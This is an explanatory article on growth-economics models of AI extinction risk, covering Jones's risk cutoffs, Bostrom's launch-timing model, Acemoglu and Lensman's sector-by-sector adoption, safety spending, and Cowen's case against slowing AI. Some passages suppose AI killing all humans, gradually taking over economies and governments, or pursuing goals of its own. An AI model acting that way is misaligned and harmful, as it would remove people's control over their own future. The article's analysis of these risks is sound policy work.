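# How growth economists weigh the cost of delaying AI against its risks

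## How Charles Jones's model weighs growth against extinction

Some growth economists, who study why living standards rise over the long run, have recently asked how much risk of human extinction is worth accepting for advanced AI that could make people much richer and longer-lived. The answer affects how fast AI should be developed, since waiting postpones both the benefits and the danger. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford's Graduate School of Business, has worked out a simple version of the calculation, which other writers have since used, altered and disputed.

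In Jones's models, existential risk means the probability that AI kills every human being. His calculations don't cover a gradual loss of human influence, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, while AI takes over running their economies and governments.

### Putting wealth and survival in the same unit

To compare riches with survival, economists need a common measure. They get one from a utility function, a formula that turns a person's yearly consumption into a measure of well-being. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, used a standard one:

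u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption, with today's US average set to 1, and γ (gamma) is risk aversion, meaning how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. Jones gives death a value of zero and adds the constant ū so that being alive has a positive value.

When γ is 1, a case known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, ū. For γ = 2, Jones's calibration sets ū at 7, and a person with average US consumption has a well-being of 6. Doubling that person's consumption would raise their well-being to 6.5, and infinite consumption would raise it to 7. All possible future economic growth is therefore worth one-sixth of what the average American already gets from being alive.

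The 6 comes from data on how people value their own survival. A typical US figure values the life of a 40-year-old, who might live another 40 years, at about $10 million, or about $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. This ratio, which Jones writes as v(c), rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them but an extra year of life matters just as much. It rises slowly with log utility, linearly with consumption when γ = 2, and with the square of consumption when γ = 3.

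The model also uses a discount rate, the yearly rate at which future well-being counts for less. At 2 percent, a steady stream of well-being that lasts forever is worth 50 times as much today as a single year of it.

### How many years to run a dangerous technology

Jones's simpler model has a single benevolent planner who chooses how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption at rate g, so consumption ends up at exp(gT) times its starting level. Each year also carries a probability δ of killing everyone, so humanity's chance of survival is exp(−δT). To keep things simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive immediately, and if people survive they enjoy the higher consumption forever. For a population N and a discount rate ρ, expected welfare is

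exp(−δT) × N × u(exp(gT)) / ρ

Now consider one more year of AI. It brings a gain of g, as a share of consumption. It also brings a probability δ of losing everything, and the loss is worth v(c) for each year of life. The planner should keep going while δ × v(c) is less than g, and stop when

v(c) = g/δ

In this setup, population and the discount rate do not affect when a planner would switch the AI off, because they scale the gain and the loss equally. A planner who cares deeply about the distant future would switch it off at the same moment as one who barely does.

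Jones tries g = 10 percent, five times the average US growth rate over the past 150 years, and δ = 1 percent. The ratio g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, up from 6 today. With log utility, v(c) is 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when consumption is about 55 times today's level. For comparison, US income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. At 10 percent growth, a 55-fold increase takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 33 percent.

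With γ = 2 and the same risk and growth, the planner stops after only four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction. This is because v(c) is now 7c − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption is 57 percent higher. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a 2 percent chance of extinction.

Jones then doubles the danger to δ = 2 percent a year. The ratio g/δ is now 5, which is less than the starting value of a year of life, 6, so the planner never switches the AI on. This holds for every γ in the exercise, since Jones calibrates them all to the same starting value. Risk aversion affects how long to run the AI but not whether to start it. With growth of 10 percent, the AI is worth starting only if δ is below 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year. If the danger is 1 percent a year, an AI that brings growth of less than 6 percent isn't worth starting.

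Under log utility, the recommended period of AI use falls from 40 years at an annual extinction risk of 1 percent, to less than seven years at 1.5 percent, to none at 2 percent. Jones describes the 1 and 2 percent figures as "completely made up", and nobody can measure the annual risk of extinction from AI to within a percentage point. The model is therefore useful for seeing which quantities matter, but it can't be used to decide whether to run the AI.

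The model also leaves out any growth that would happen without AI, so the planner is choosing between AI and stagnation. Tom Houlden's post *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), which summarizes and extends Jones's paper, adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year and lets the risk build up year by year. With utility close to logarithmic, the best length of time to use AI fell from 37 years to 15. In another case it fell to zero. The change was small where AI growth was very fast, because by the time the AI is turned off people are so rich that another 2 percent a year makes little difference.

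### A single gamble, and the prize of longer life

In Jones's richer model, society either adopts AI permanently or never does, rather than choosing how long to use it. Without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows 10 percent a year or, in an extreme case that economists call a singularity, jumps immediately to infinity. Adopting AI also carries a one-time probability δ that everyone dies at the moment of adoption.

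The planner adds up the discounted well-being of everyone alive at every date, calls the total U, and adopts AI if (1 − δ) × U with AI is greater than U without it. The risk cutoff, the highest extinction probability at which adoption still raises expected welfare, is then

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

Jones no longer has to invent a risk. Anyone with an estimate can hold it up against the cutoff. These are the cutoffs in the 2023 working paper:

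| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (nearly log) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The γ = 2 row is easy to reproduce by hand. Jones uses a discount rate of 1 percent, net of births, and deaths add another 1 percent because people get no utility after they die, so the effective rate is 2 percent. A population living at the ceiling of 7 forever would have a welfare of 7/0.02 = 350. Ordinary growth brings people close to the ceiling only slowly, and the shortfall along the way lowers welfare by 25, to 325. Growth of 10 percent shrinks the shortfall to 8.3, for a total of 341.7, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption, which removes the shortfall, raises welfare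 only to 350, for a cutoff of 7.1 percent.

When γ is 1 (log utility) or below, utility has no upper bound, so the cutoff for infinite consumption is 100 percent, and the planner would accept any risk of extinction short of certainty. Jones finds this "unappealing" and notes that much of economics works with γ above 1 for similar reasons. The cutoff also depends on how far above 1 γ is. The pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts the measured value at around 1.5. At that value, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 10 percent for fast growth, twice the figure for γ = 2.

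Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner find a similar split using a separate model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Unless utility is unbounded, their planner would pay heavily to reduce existential risk and, if the risk cannot be eliminated, may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. They define "existential risk" more broadly than Jones does, including futures in which people survive but are stuck in a drastically worse state.

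Jones's results no longer favor caution in the right-hand half of the table, where AI also cures enough disease to halve mortality, from 1 percent a year to 0.5, so that people live to 200. In the γ = 2 case, the effective discount rate drops from 2 percent to 1.5. Living at the ceiling is then worth 7/0.015, or 467, and subtracting a small shortfall gives a total of 458 with AI. The cutoff rises from 4.9 percent to 29 percent. Nearly all of this increase comes from lower mortality, since the same formula still gives about 26 percent when mortality is halved but growth stays at an ordinary 2 percent.

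The reason is that the utility from extra consumption has a ceiling, which doesn't limit the value of extra years of life. Jones says reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as extinction risk. A summary of his May 2023 lecture by Markus' Academy (2025), an online series based at Princeton, describes the planner as now trading "lives vs lives" instead of lives against consumption. A third more life-years would roughly balance a one-in-four chance of having none.

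Some of those extra life-years belong to additional people. Births in the model are a fixed share of the living population, so the population grows permanently faster when fewer people die. To check whether this drives the result, Jones imagines a world with a constant number of births, a fixed lifespan and no discounting. Doubling the lifespan in that world doubles the number of people alive at any time, and a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would still accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to achieve it.

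### Counting the future more heavily

If AI only raises consumption, a planner who cares more about future generations accepts less risk of extinction. Jones lowers the discount rate, net of births, from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, which leaves an effective rate of 0.55 percent once deaths are included. The cutoff for a singularity then falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent with γ = 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent with γ = 3. As the effective rate approaches zero, so does the cutoff, because a finite gain in well-being can't justify any risk to an endless future.

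Once AI also halves mortality, the same change in discounting raises the cutoff to 91 percent. The effective discount rate is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it, so a constant stream of well-being is worth 11 times as much in the world that adopted AI. Half a percentage point of mortality has such a large effect because Jones chose a discount rate that brings the effective rate with AI close to zero. In his constant-births example, which has no discounting, the cutoff is at most 50 percent. Much of the 91 percent therefore comes from permanently faster population growth.

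Jones seems to have dropped this figure in revision. The published version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in December 2024. Some months earlier, Houlden described a reworked model with two discount rates, one that people apply to their own later years and another that the planner applies to generations not yet born. In that model, longer life is worth the same proportion more to each person, however heavily the planner weighs the unborn. With a personal discount rate of 1 percent, a life with 1 percent mortality counts as 50 years and a life with 0.5 percent mortality as about 67. The cutoff is one minus the ratio of 50 to 67, or about 25 percent.

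Jones's own account of the published article, in July 2025 slides titled *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), agrees with this. The slides list a 33 percent risk for log utility, "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3, and 25 percent when AI halves mortality, even if the social discount rate falls to zero. The working paper's figure for γ = 2 was 4.9 percent, more than twice as high. The drop fits Houlden's explanation of discounting in the revised model, which is that future generations will be richer than the present one even at 2 percent growth, so a planner who gives them more weight gains less from faster growth.

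In both versions, faster growth alone justifies a small risk and longer lives justify a large one. But Jones's claim that caring about the long run can justify a 90 percent gamble appears only in the 2023 draft.

### What the numbers rest on

harsimony collected published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe and found a median of 25 percent. These estimates are opinions, and the people who publish them are not a random sample. The median is far above the γ = 2 cutoff for growth alone and just below the one for growth with halved mortality, so at that risk the result depends on how much AI would reduce mortality. Jones argues that an AI able to bring 10 percent growth would surely bring medical advances too, which is plausible, but he chose the halving of mortality for illustration. He also assumes that mortality would stay at 1 percent forever without AI. If medicine kept improving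 without AI, the benefit of AI would be smaller.

Jones's model scores both death and extinction as zero. Scoring death as zero is harmless in itself, because any other number would work as long as the gap between death and ordinary life stayed the same. But giving extinction the same score means that nothing is subtracted for the loss of everything earlier generations built, or for the way humanity ends. If a planner thought extinction was as bad as the ordinary future without AI is good, the cutoff in the γ = 2 case would fall from 29 percent to about 17 percent with fast growth and halved mortality, and from 4.9 percent to 2.5 percent with growth alone.

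Houlden reports an objection from the economist Philip Trammell that invention may raise the ceiling on well-being. A person with unlimited wealth today can buy medicines and devices that no amount of money could have bought a thousand years ago. If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8 while the world without AI stayed at 7, the γ = 2 cutoff for infinite consumption would rise from 7 percent to about 19 percent. Jones's caution about growth depends on the assumption that people in the future will only be able to buy more of the same kinds of goods.

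The acceptable level of risk also depends on who decides. Jones's planner weighs the well-being of identical people, but real people differ in ways that change the model's answer. In the years-of-use model with γ = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone with half the average US consumption, and running the AI makes sense even at a 2 percent annual risk. For someone with twice the average, a year of life is worth 13 years of consumption, and the AI is too dangerous even at 1 percent. Both would face the same extinction, so no level of risk suits both. Jones infers that poor countries may be more willing to gamble than rich ones. He also told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), that the entrepreneurs building AI may tolerate more risk than the average person does. In practice, they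 are closer to the decision than any planner is. Jones also assumes that everyone shares the gains equally, which is optimistic for a technology that a few companies own.

Jones's model treats extinction as the sum of individual deaths, the premise that has drawn the most interesting objections. In his slides, he writes that each person dies of cancer or AI, and only the total risk matters. He concedes in the working paper that this treats a 10 percent chance of human extinction as equivalent to the death of 10 percent of the population, that many people instinctively disagree, and that following their instincts could lead to lower cutoffs.

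Treating extinction as a special kind of loss has some justification, because the survivors of a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity could have more children and rebuild. In Jones's model they don't. Births are a fixed share of the living, so a population that loses a tenth stays a tenth smaller forever than it would have been, and the model treats extinction risk and individual mortality risk as equivalent by assumption. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) separate the two risks and find that reproduction can partly or fully hedge against individual mortality but not against extinction. They also find that the threat of extinction makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to invest in preventing it, so people may not take the care that a planner should.

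Another way to express the instinct is to make the planner averse to risks over the number of people, just as γ makes them averse to risks over consumption. harsimony tried this, starting from Jones's 2023 model, which had a cutoff of about 30 percent. Letting AI raise population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, instead of only lowering mortality, raised the cutoff to 52 percent. Making well-being logarithmic in population then lowered it to 36 percent, and a more sharply curved function lowered it to 8 percent.

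The 36 percent figure is unreliable because it depends on whether people are counted singly or in billions. harsimony sets the starting population to 1 on the grounds that adding a constant to a utility function changes nothing, but the constant matters here because the cutoff is a ratio measured from extinction, where utility is zero. The spread from 8 to 52 percent is still informative, because a planner's attitude to population size, which no market data can settle, changes the answer about as much as the choice between log utility and γ = 2.

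Jones cautions that his results are neither predictive nor prescriptive. In the working paper, he sets aside the question of how anyone would shut AI down and the possibility of making AI safer first. He notes that it may be optimal to wait until the risk can be lowered, and that his calculations apply once it can't be lowered any further.

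## What a delay costs and what it can buy

Jones doesn't calculate the cost of waiting, but we can do so with his second model by moving the adoption date back a year. The figures below apply his formula to that case and are not his own.

This example assumes γ = 2, AI growth of 10 percent and a one-time extinction risk of 4 percent, just under the 4.9 percent cutoff. Adopting AI immediately gives an expected welfare of 0.96 × 341.7, or 328. If the planner waits a year, people live through an ordinary year, worth about 6 units, and then adopt AI from a slightly higher income. If the risk is still 4 percent, expected welfare is 327.6. Waiting therefore lowers expected welfare by 0.4 units, the value of about three and a half weeks of ordinary life. To make up for that loss, the delay must reduce the extinction risk by about 0.12 percentage points, from 4 percent to 3.88 percent.

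If AI would also halve mortality, a one-year delay loses 2.6 units, or about five months of ordinary life, and must lower the risk by 0.58 percentage points to be justified. Most of this loss comes from the deaths of the half a percent of people whom AI would have kept alive that year. A small cut in risk justifies waiting in both cases because waiting only postpones the benefits, while extinction cancels them. The required cut is even smaller when AI is more dangerous, because the planner is postponing a worse gamble. At a starting risk of 20 percent, with mortality halved, it is 0.26 points.

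The delays under discussion in late 2026 are much shorter than a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research. He also proposed a legal requirement to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. If a 90-day rule held back all of AI's benefits by 90 days, it would need to lower the risk by about 0.03 points to be worthwhile, or by 0.14 points with halved mortality. The larger figure is less than 4 percent of the risk assumed here.

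A pause by one company may delay AI's benefits and dangers by much less than the length of the pause. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A delay that short sacrifices almost none of AI's benefits, but it also gives everyone else almost no extra time to prepare.

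### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) estimates a much greater loss from waiting. He counts only people who are alive today and asks when launching superintelligence would give them the most years of life. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who will eventually die without surgery, but for whom surgery is dangerous.

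His simplest version offers a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching carries a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

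This is true for any x below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

People can also wait for a safer launch. In the timing version, 2.5 percent of people die each year before launch, and about 0.07 percent afterward. The launch risk starts at p₀ and falls by a constant fraction s each year as safety research advances. The best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)], where r = −ln(1 − s)

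Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after launch. When the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. It produces these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
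| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense only when the danger is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. Very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, while very slow progress means that people die waiting for little gain in safety. The formula also implies a target risk that doesn't depend on the initial risk. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, people should launch once the risk has dropped to about 19 percent. If it improves by 50 percent a year, they should wait until the risk falls to about 3 percent.

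At a launch risk of 4 percent, a year's delay in Bostrom's model must cut the risk by about 2.4 percentage points to be worthwhile, four times the figure from Jones's model with halved mortality. The results differ mainly because Jones assumes AI lowers yearly mortality from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, while Bostrom assumes it lowers mortality from 2.5 percent to almost nothing. The case for launching quickly therefore depends on AI preventing nearly all deaths. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the best delay at a 20 percent risk and 10 percent yearly progress would rise from eight months to almost 11 years.

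The waits in Bostrom's model get longer if he discounts future years at 3 percent, or if he assumes that people value an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries. They get shorter if he assumes that life after launch is twice as good.

In the refinement that matters most for policy, Bostrom lets the speed of safety research change over time. Until someone builds a system capable of superintelligence, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once the system exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. The best pause is often a few months or a few years, after the system is built but before people deploy it widely. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," and in some scenarios he finds it worth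 speeding up the earlier stage to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

By this reasoning, a delay now and an equally long delay just before deployment are worth different amounts. But both the burst of safety progress and its timing are assumptions. The advice also requires a developer to stop just when a finished system is most valuable to it. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer use up its lead over competitors by taking extra precautions, but he notes that any such lead is currently a few months.

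He also says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. Nobody controls the launch date, and an attempted pause could come too early, push AI work into military programs or less careful countries, or become permanent. It could also let computing power build up, making progress more abrupt when the pause ends.

Houlden extended Jones's model to let annual risk fall during a pause. He originally found pauses worthwhile only when risk fell fast and either utility was close to logarithmic or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he reported a coding error, and with the corrected code, pauses are worthwhile in more cases.

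### Whose lives count, and who consents

The main objection to Bostrom's model is that leaving out future generations largely determines its answer. If nobody after the present generation matters, extinction takes away only the remaining decades of people who will die anyway. Bostrom acknowledges that his 2003 work, which counted future people, found that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. In reply to critics, he has said that he considers the narrower view one part of a more plausible mixed view, not a complete ethics. He also argues that governments already give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

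That is a fair defense of studying the question, but it doesn't make the 97 percent figure a guide to what existing people want. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that most people would reject such a gamble, partly because they care about what happens after they die. Bostrom does consider concern for others, but only for others now alive. He argues that grandparents who want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake roughly balance younger people who want an earlier one for their parents. That argument doesn't address a wish for humanity to continue.

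Haggstrom also argues that nobody should take a risk of this size without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and says that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. The surgery analogy is weakest here, because a patient can refuse an operation. Bostrom does recognize that the old, the sick and the poor gain more from an early launch than the young and comfortable, and he suggests that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the wait. But people who would gain from an early launch haven't necessarily agreed to the risk.

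Another objection is that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that this would change the result. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year wait would carry no more risk of death for them than a wait of less than ten years does today. He treats this as a special case and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

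### Adopting AI one sector at a time

In Bostrom's model, delay helps because it gives researchers time to make AI safer. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) argues that waiting can help even if nobody makes AI safer, because society may learn whether it is dangerous. Their planner can let AI into the economy one sector at a time rather than having to accept or refuse it as a whole.

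Each sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster comes, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and a more capable technology does more damage. The planner would then like to switch back, but with some probability a sector can't. The paper's example is schooling, where removing AI may be impossible even after everyone knows that it harms learning.

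Acemoglu and Lensman's damage term covers more than the extinction risk Jones considers. They have in mind existential risk, but also mass unemployment, cyberattacks and disinformation that harms democracy.

For a sector that suits both technologies equally well, the planner should adopt the new one when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is this year's gain, the sector's output with the new technology minus its output with the old. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket contains the loss from being trapped, which is all the future output of the old technology plus yearly damage of d times what the new technology produces. The growth rates of the old and new technologies are g_O and g_N, and ρ is the discount rate.

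In their example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors that adopt AI can't switch back. An adopting sector therefore starts with about a 0.5 percent chance per year of ending up trapped. The old technology grows 2 percent a year, the new one 2.6 percent, and the discount rate is 4 percent. For a sector with d = 3, being trapped costs about as much as 193 years of its current output, so the expected cost of using AI for the first year is nearly a year's output. The two technologies start out equally productive, so there is no gain to offset that cost.

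Over time, the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, and each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability of one. That estimate falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. Sectors where AI could do little damage should adopt it first, and the more dangerous ones should follow as confidence in its safety grows. Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption takes about 40 years.

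If the new technology grows 3.8 percent a year instead of 2.6, full adoption takes almost 60 years. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. The other is that discounting at 4 percent barely shrinks damage or benefits that grow at 3.8 percent. The loss from being trapped in the d = 3 sector therefore rises from 193 years of output to 1,050, while the planner loses little by receiving the benefits later.

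With these numbers, the adoption rule lets the faster-growing technology into its first sectors sooner than the slower one, after about 9 years instead of 18. But it reaches half of the economy later, after about 48 years instead of 35.

The result, which the economist Tyler Cowen disputes, depends heavily on growth staying close to the discount rate but below it. The model doesn't work with Jones's 10 percent growth and a 4 percent discount rate, because the value of the future would be infinite. It also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people discover harms mainly through use, they would learn less with AI kept out of most sectors, and early trials in a few places might be the better policy. Acemoglu and Lensman raise this possibility, and add that faster adoption could be best if rules can prevent misuse.

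In this model, sectors wait to use AI while the technology keeps improving at full speed, so the delay also differs from a pause in AI research. Private firms would adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. The paper suggests taxing AI use in each sector to cover the share of the damage that firms don't bear, or barring AI from the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks small enough.

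### Spending on safety instead of waiting

Spending can also lower the risk. In a March 2025 draft, Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much of its income society should spend on making AI safer. With a life again valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000.

How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's baseline, a 1 percent extinction risk arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This counts only the welfare of people now alive. Giving weight to one future generation of the same size raises the best level of spending to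 29.5 percent of GDP a year.

On the scale used earlier for delay, giving up 15.8 percent of consumption for ten years is about as bad as losing three months of ordinary life. That is worse than a one-year delay if AI only raises growth, but not as bad as a one-year delay if AI also halves mortality. Spending is therefore better than delay when AI would save many lives, provided that the spending reduces risk as much as the delay would.

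Nobody knows whether safety spending can reduce AI's existential risk. Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the size of the risk, the share of it that spending can remove and how effective the spending is. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in 33.1 percent of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending did too little. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, and he has no data on how well safety spending works. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the published chapter, keeps the more modest conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers.

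### Slow benefits and fast harms

All of Jones's earlier calculations assume that the benefits of AI begin as soon as society adopts it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones now expects the benefits to take much longer to arrive because of what he calls "weak links." Most work requires many different tasks, and the tasks that machines can't yet do limit the value of the ones they can. For example, a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power available in the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

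In slides from May 2026, Jones estimates that unlimited free software would make the United States only about 2 percent richer, since software is about 2 percent of GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another of his illustrations, in which replacing all cognitive labor, about half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent. Jones still thinks growth could eventually accelerate sharply, once machines can do nearly all of the remaining tasks.

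Harm could come before that, because a chain fails if one link breaks. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system or a virology lab. Jones concludes that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks.

This timing weakens the case for adopting AI in his 2023 model. If the extinction risk still comes at adoption but faster growth and lower mortality arrive 20 years later, the risk cutoff with γ = 2 falls from 4.9 percent to about 2.3 percent for growth alone. When AI also halves mortality, the cutoff falls from 29 percent to about 21 percent. At a 4 percent risk, AI that only raises growth is no longer worth adopting. If it also halves mortality, a year's delay has to lower the risk by about 0.38 percentage points to be worthwhile, instead of 0.58.

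## Tyler Cowen's case against slowing AI

The models so far start from a chance of catastrophe and calculate how a planner should respond. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, thinks this is the wrong place to start. He argues from history and judgment rather than equations, so readers can evaluate his case only by deciding whether they accept its premises.

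Cowen made his fullest case against slowing AI in a March 2023 essay, which the online newspaper The Free Press reprinted that May. He begins by saying that most Americans alive today have had unusually sheltered lives, because American dominance of much of the world kept them safe and technology changed slowly. He argues that AI will end the slow change and that conflicts over Ukraine and Taiwan may end the dominance. In his view, upheaval is normal in history, and people who have lived "outside of history" are badly prepared for upheaval to return.

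Cowen also argues that nobody can foresee where radical change leads. When the printing press appeared, nobody predicted that it would help bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions or spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and Cowen would still choose to have it. For AI he recommends "radical agnosticism," which means treating every specific scenario as unlikely, including human extinction. He thinks long speculation makes people too gloomy, because it is easier to describe how a society could be destroyed than how a transformed one would hold together.

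Cowen argues that the old stability is ending anyway, so the question is whether people get anything in return for the disruption. This is his reply to the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He thinks AI could make intelligence cheap, help with other existential risks and prolong American dominance. If the United States waited, he says, China might build AI first, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement. He concludes that "we should take the plunge" while continuing to work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

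The essay treats halting AI and slowing it as one question, but governments or companies might be able to delay AI by six months even if nobody can prevent it forever.

### Does uncertainty count in AI's favor?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. He accuses Cowen of reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander argues that if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but that uncertainty would not be a reason to relax.

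Cowen might mean that no major invention has ever wiped out humanity. Alexander answers that one could instead compare AI to the dozen or so times that human ancestors gave rise to a more intelligent species, which he says then wiped them out. His history is debatable, but the answer does depend on the comparison. Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of many possible futures, but listing more harmless futures doesn't make extinction less likely.

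Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent. He also says that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 percent probability. This rule has a similar flaw to counting futures, since the answer depends on how someone words the statement. But he is right that ignorance is not evidence of safety. Cowen treats the future as unpredictable, yet he also predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad and that AI may extend American dominance.

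Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares most of Cowen's enthusiasm for growth and technology, disputes the idea that fear of AI depends on long chains of speculation. He thinks the world suits people because human intelligence has shaped it with no other intelligence opposing it. Once something smarter and faster shapes the world instead, he expects most outcomes to be bad for people, whatever the details. Someone at the discovery of fire couldn't have foreseen the steam engine, but could have guessed that humans would come to dominate other animals. Cowen could reject Mowshowitz's assumption that advanced AI will pursue goals of its own or goals that people give it carelessly, but he can't rebut the argument just by saying that nobody can predict the details.

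In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a crash program on alignment, modeled on the US effort to produce COVID vaccines. He rejected both a shutdown and simply going ahead with AI. Cowen also supports alignment research, but he doesn't make going ahead conditional on its success.

Cowen doesn't seem to have answered Alexander or Mowshowitz directly. He came closer to Alexander's view in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (Cowen 2026), a July talk at Google DeepMind. He said people should be broadly agnostic about a change this big, and "if you're agnostic, you ought to be worried," since life is good now and could get worse. He was talking about upheaval in politics and the professions, not extinction, and he still expected strong AI to do more good than harm.

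### Starting from a probability of doom

In a November 2023 Bloomberg column, reprinted by Advisor Perspectives, Cowen explained why he distrusts questions about the probability of doom. He argues that nobody can honestly answer "zero," so people start debating how much caution a small chance of extinction justifies. He says weighing the risk against higher productivity, "as one Stanford economist does in a recent study," still leaves people scared. He doesn't name the economist, but the description fits Jones's working paper from the same year.

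Cowen takes it as given that AI is coming and argues for making it safer. He also thinks AI is more likely to lower total existential risk than to raise it, because better science could help against pandemics, asteroids and other threats. He uses "existential risk" more loosely than Jones, to include disasters that would leave survivors but cripple civilization.

Jones's model leaves out other sources of extinction, which is a real gap. Suppose that humanity without AI faced a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction, or nearly 10 percent a century, and that AI would remove it. Under Jones's formula, with γ = 2 and growth of 10 percent, the risk cutoff would rise from 4.9 percent to about 9.6 percent. But if AI instead added an ongoing risk of 0.1 percent a year to a world that had none, the cutoff would fall almost to zero. It therefore matters a great deal whether AI raises or lowers other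 risks, and Cowen concedes that there is no scientific way to measure this.

He also points out that financial markets show no sign of impending catastrophe, and that the AI pessimists he meets haven't adjusted their investments. Nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction, but Cowen expects a turbulent period first, when a trader could profit. His argument works only if the danger becomes visible before it becomes fatal. People who fear AI may also expect AI companies to boom in the meantime. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026), which responds to a recent version of Cowen's challenge, the journalist Matthew Yglesias says the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia.

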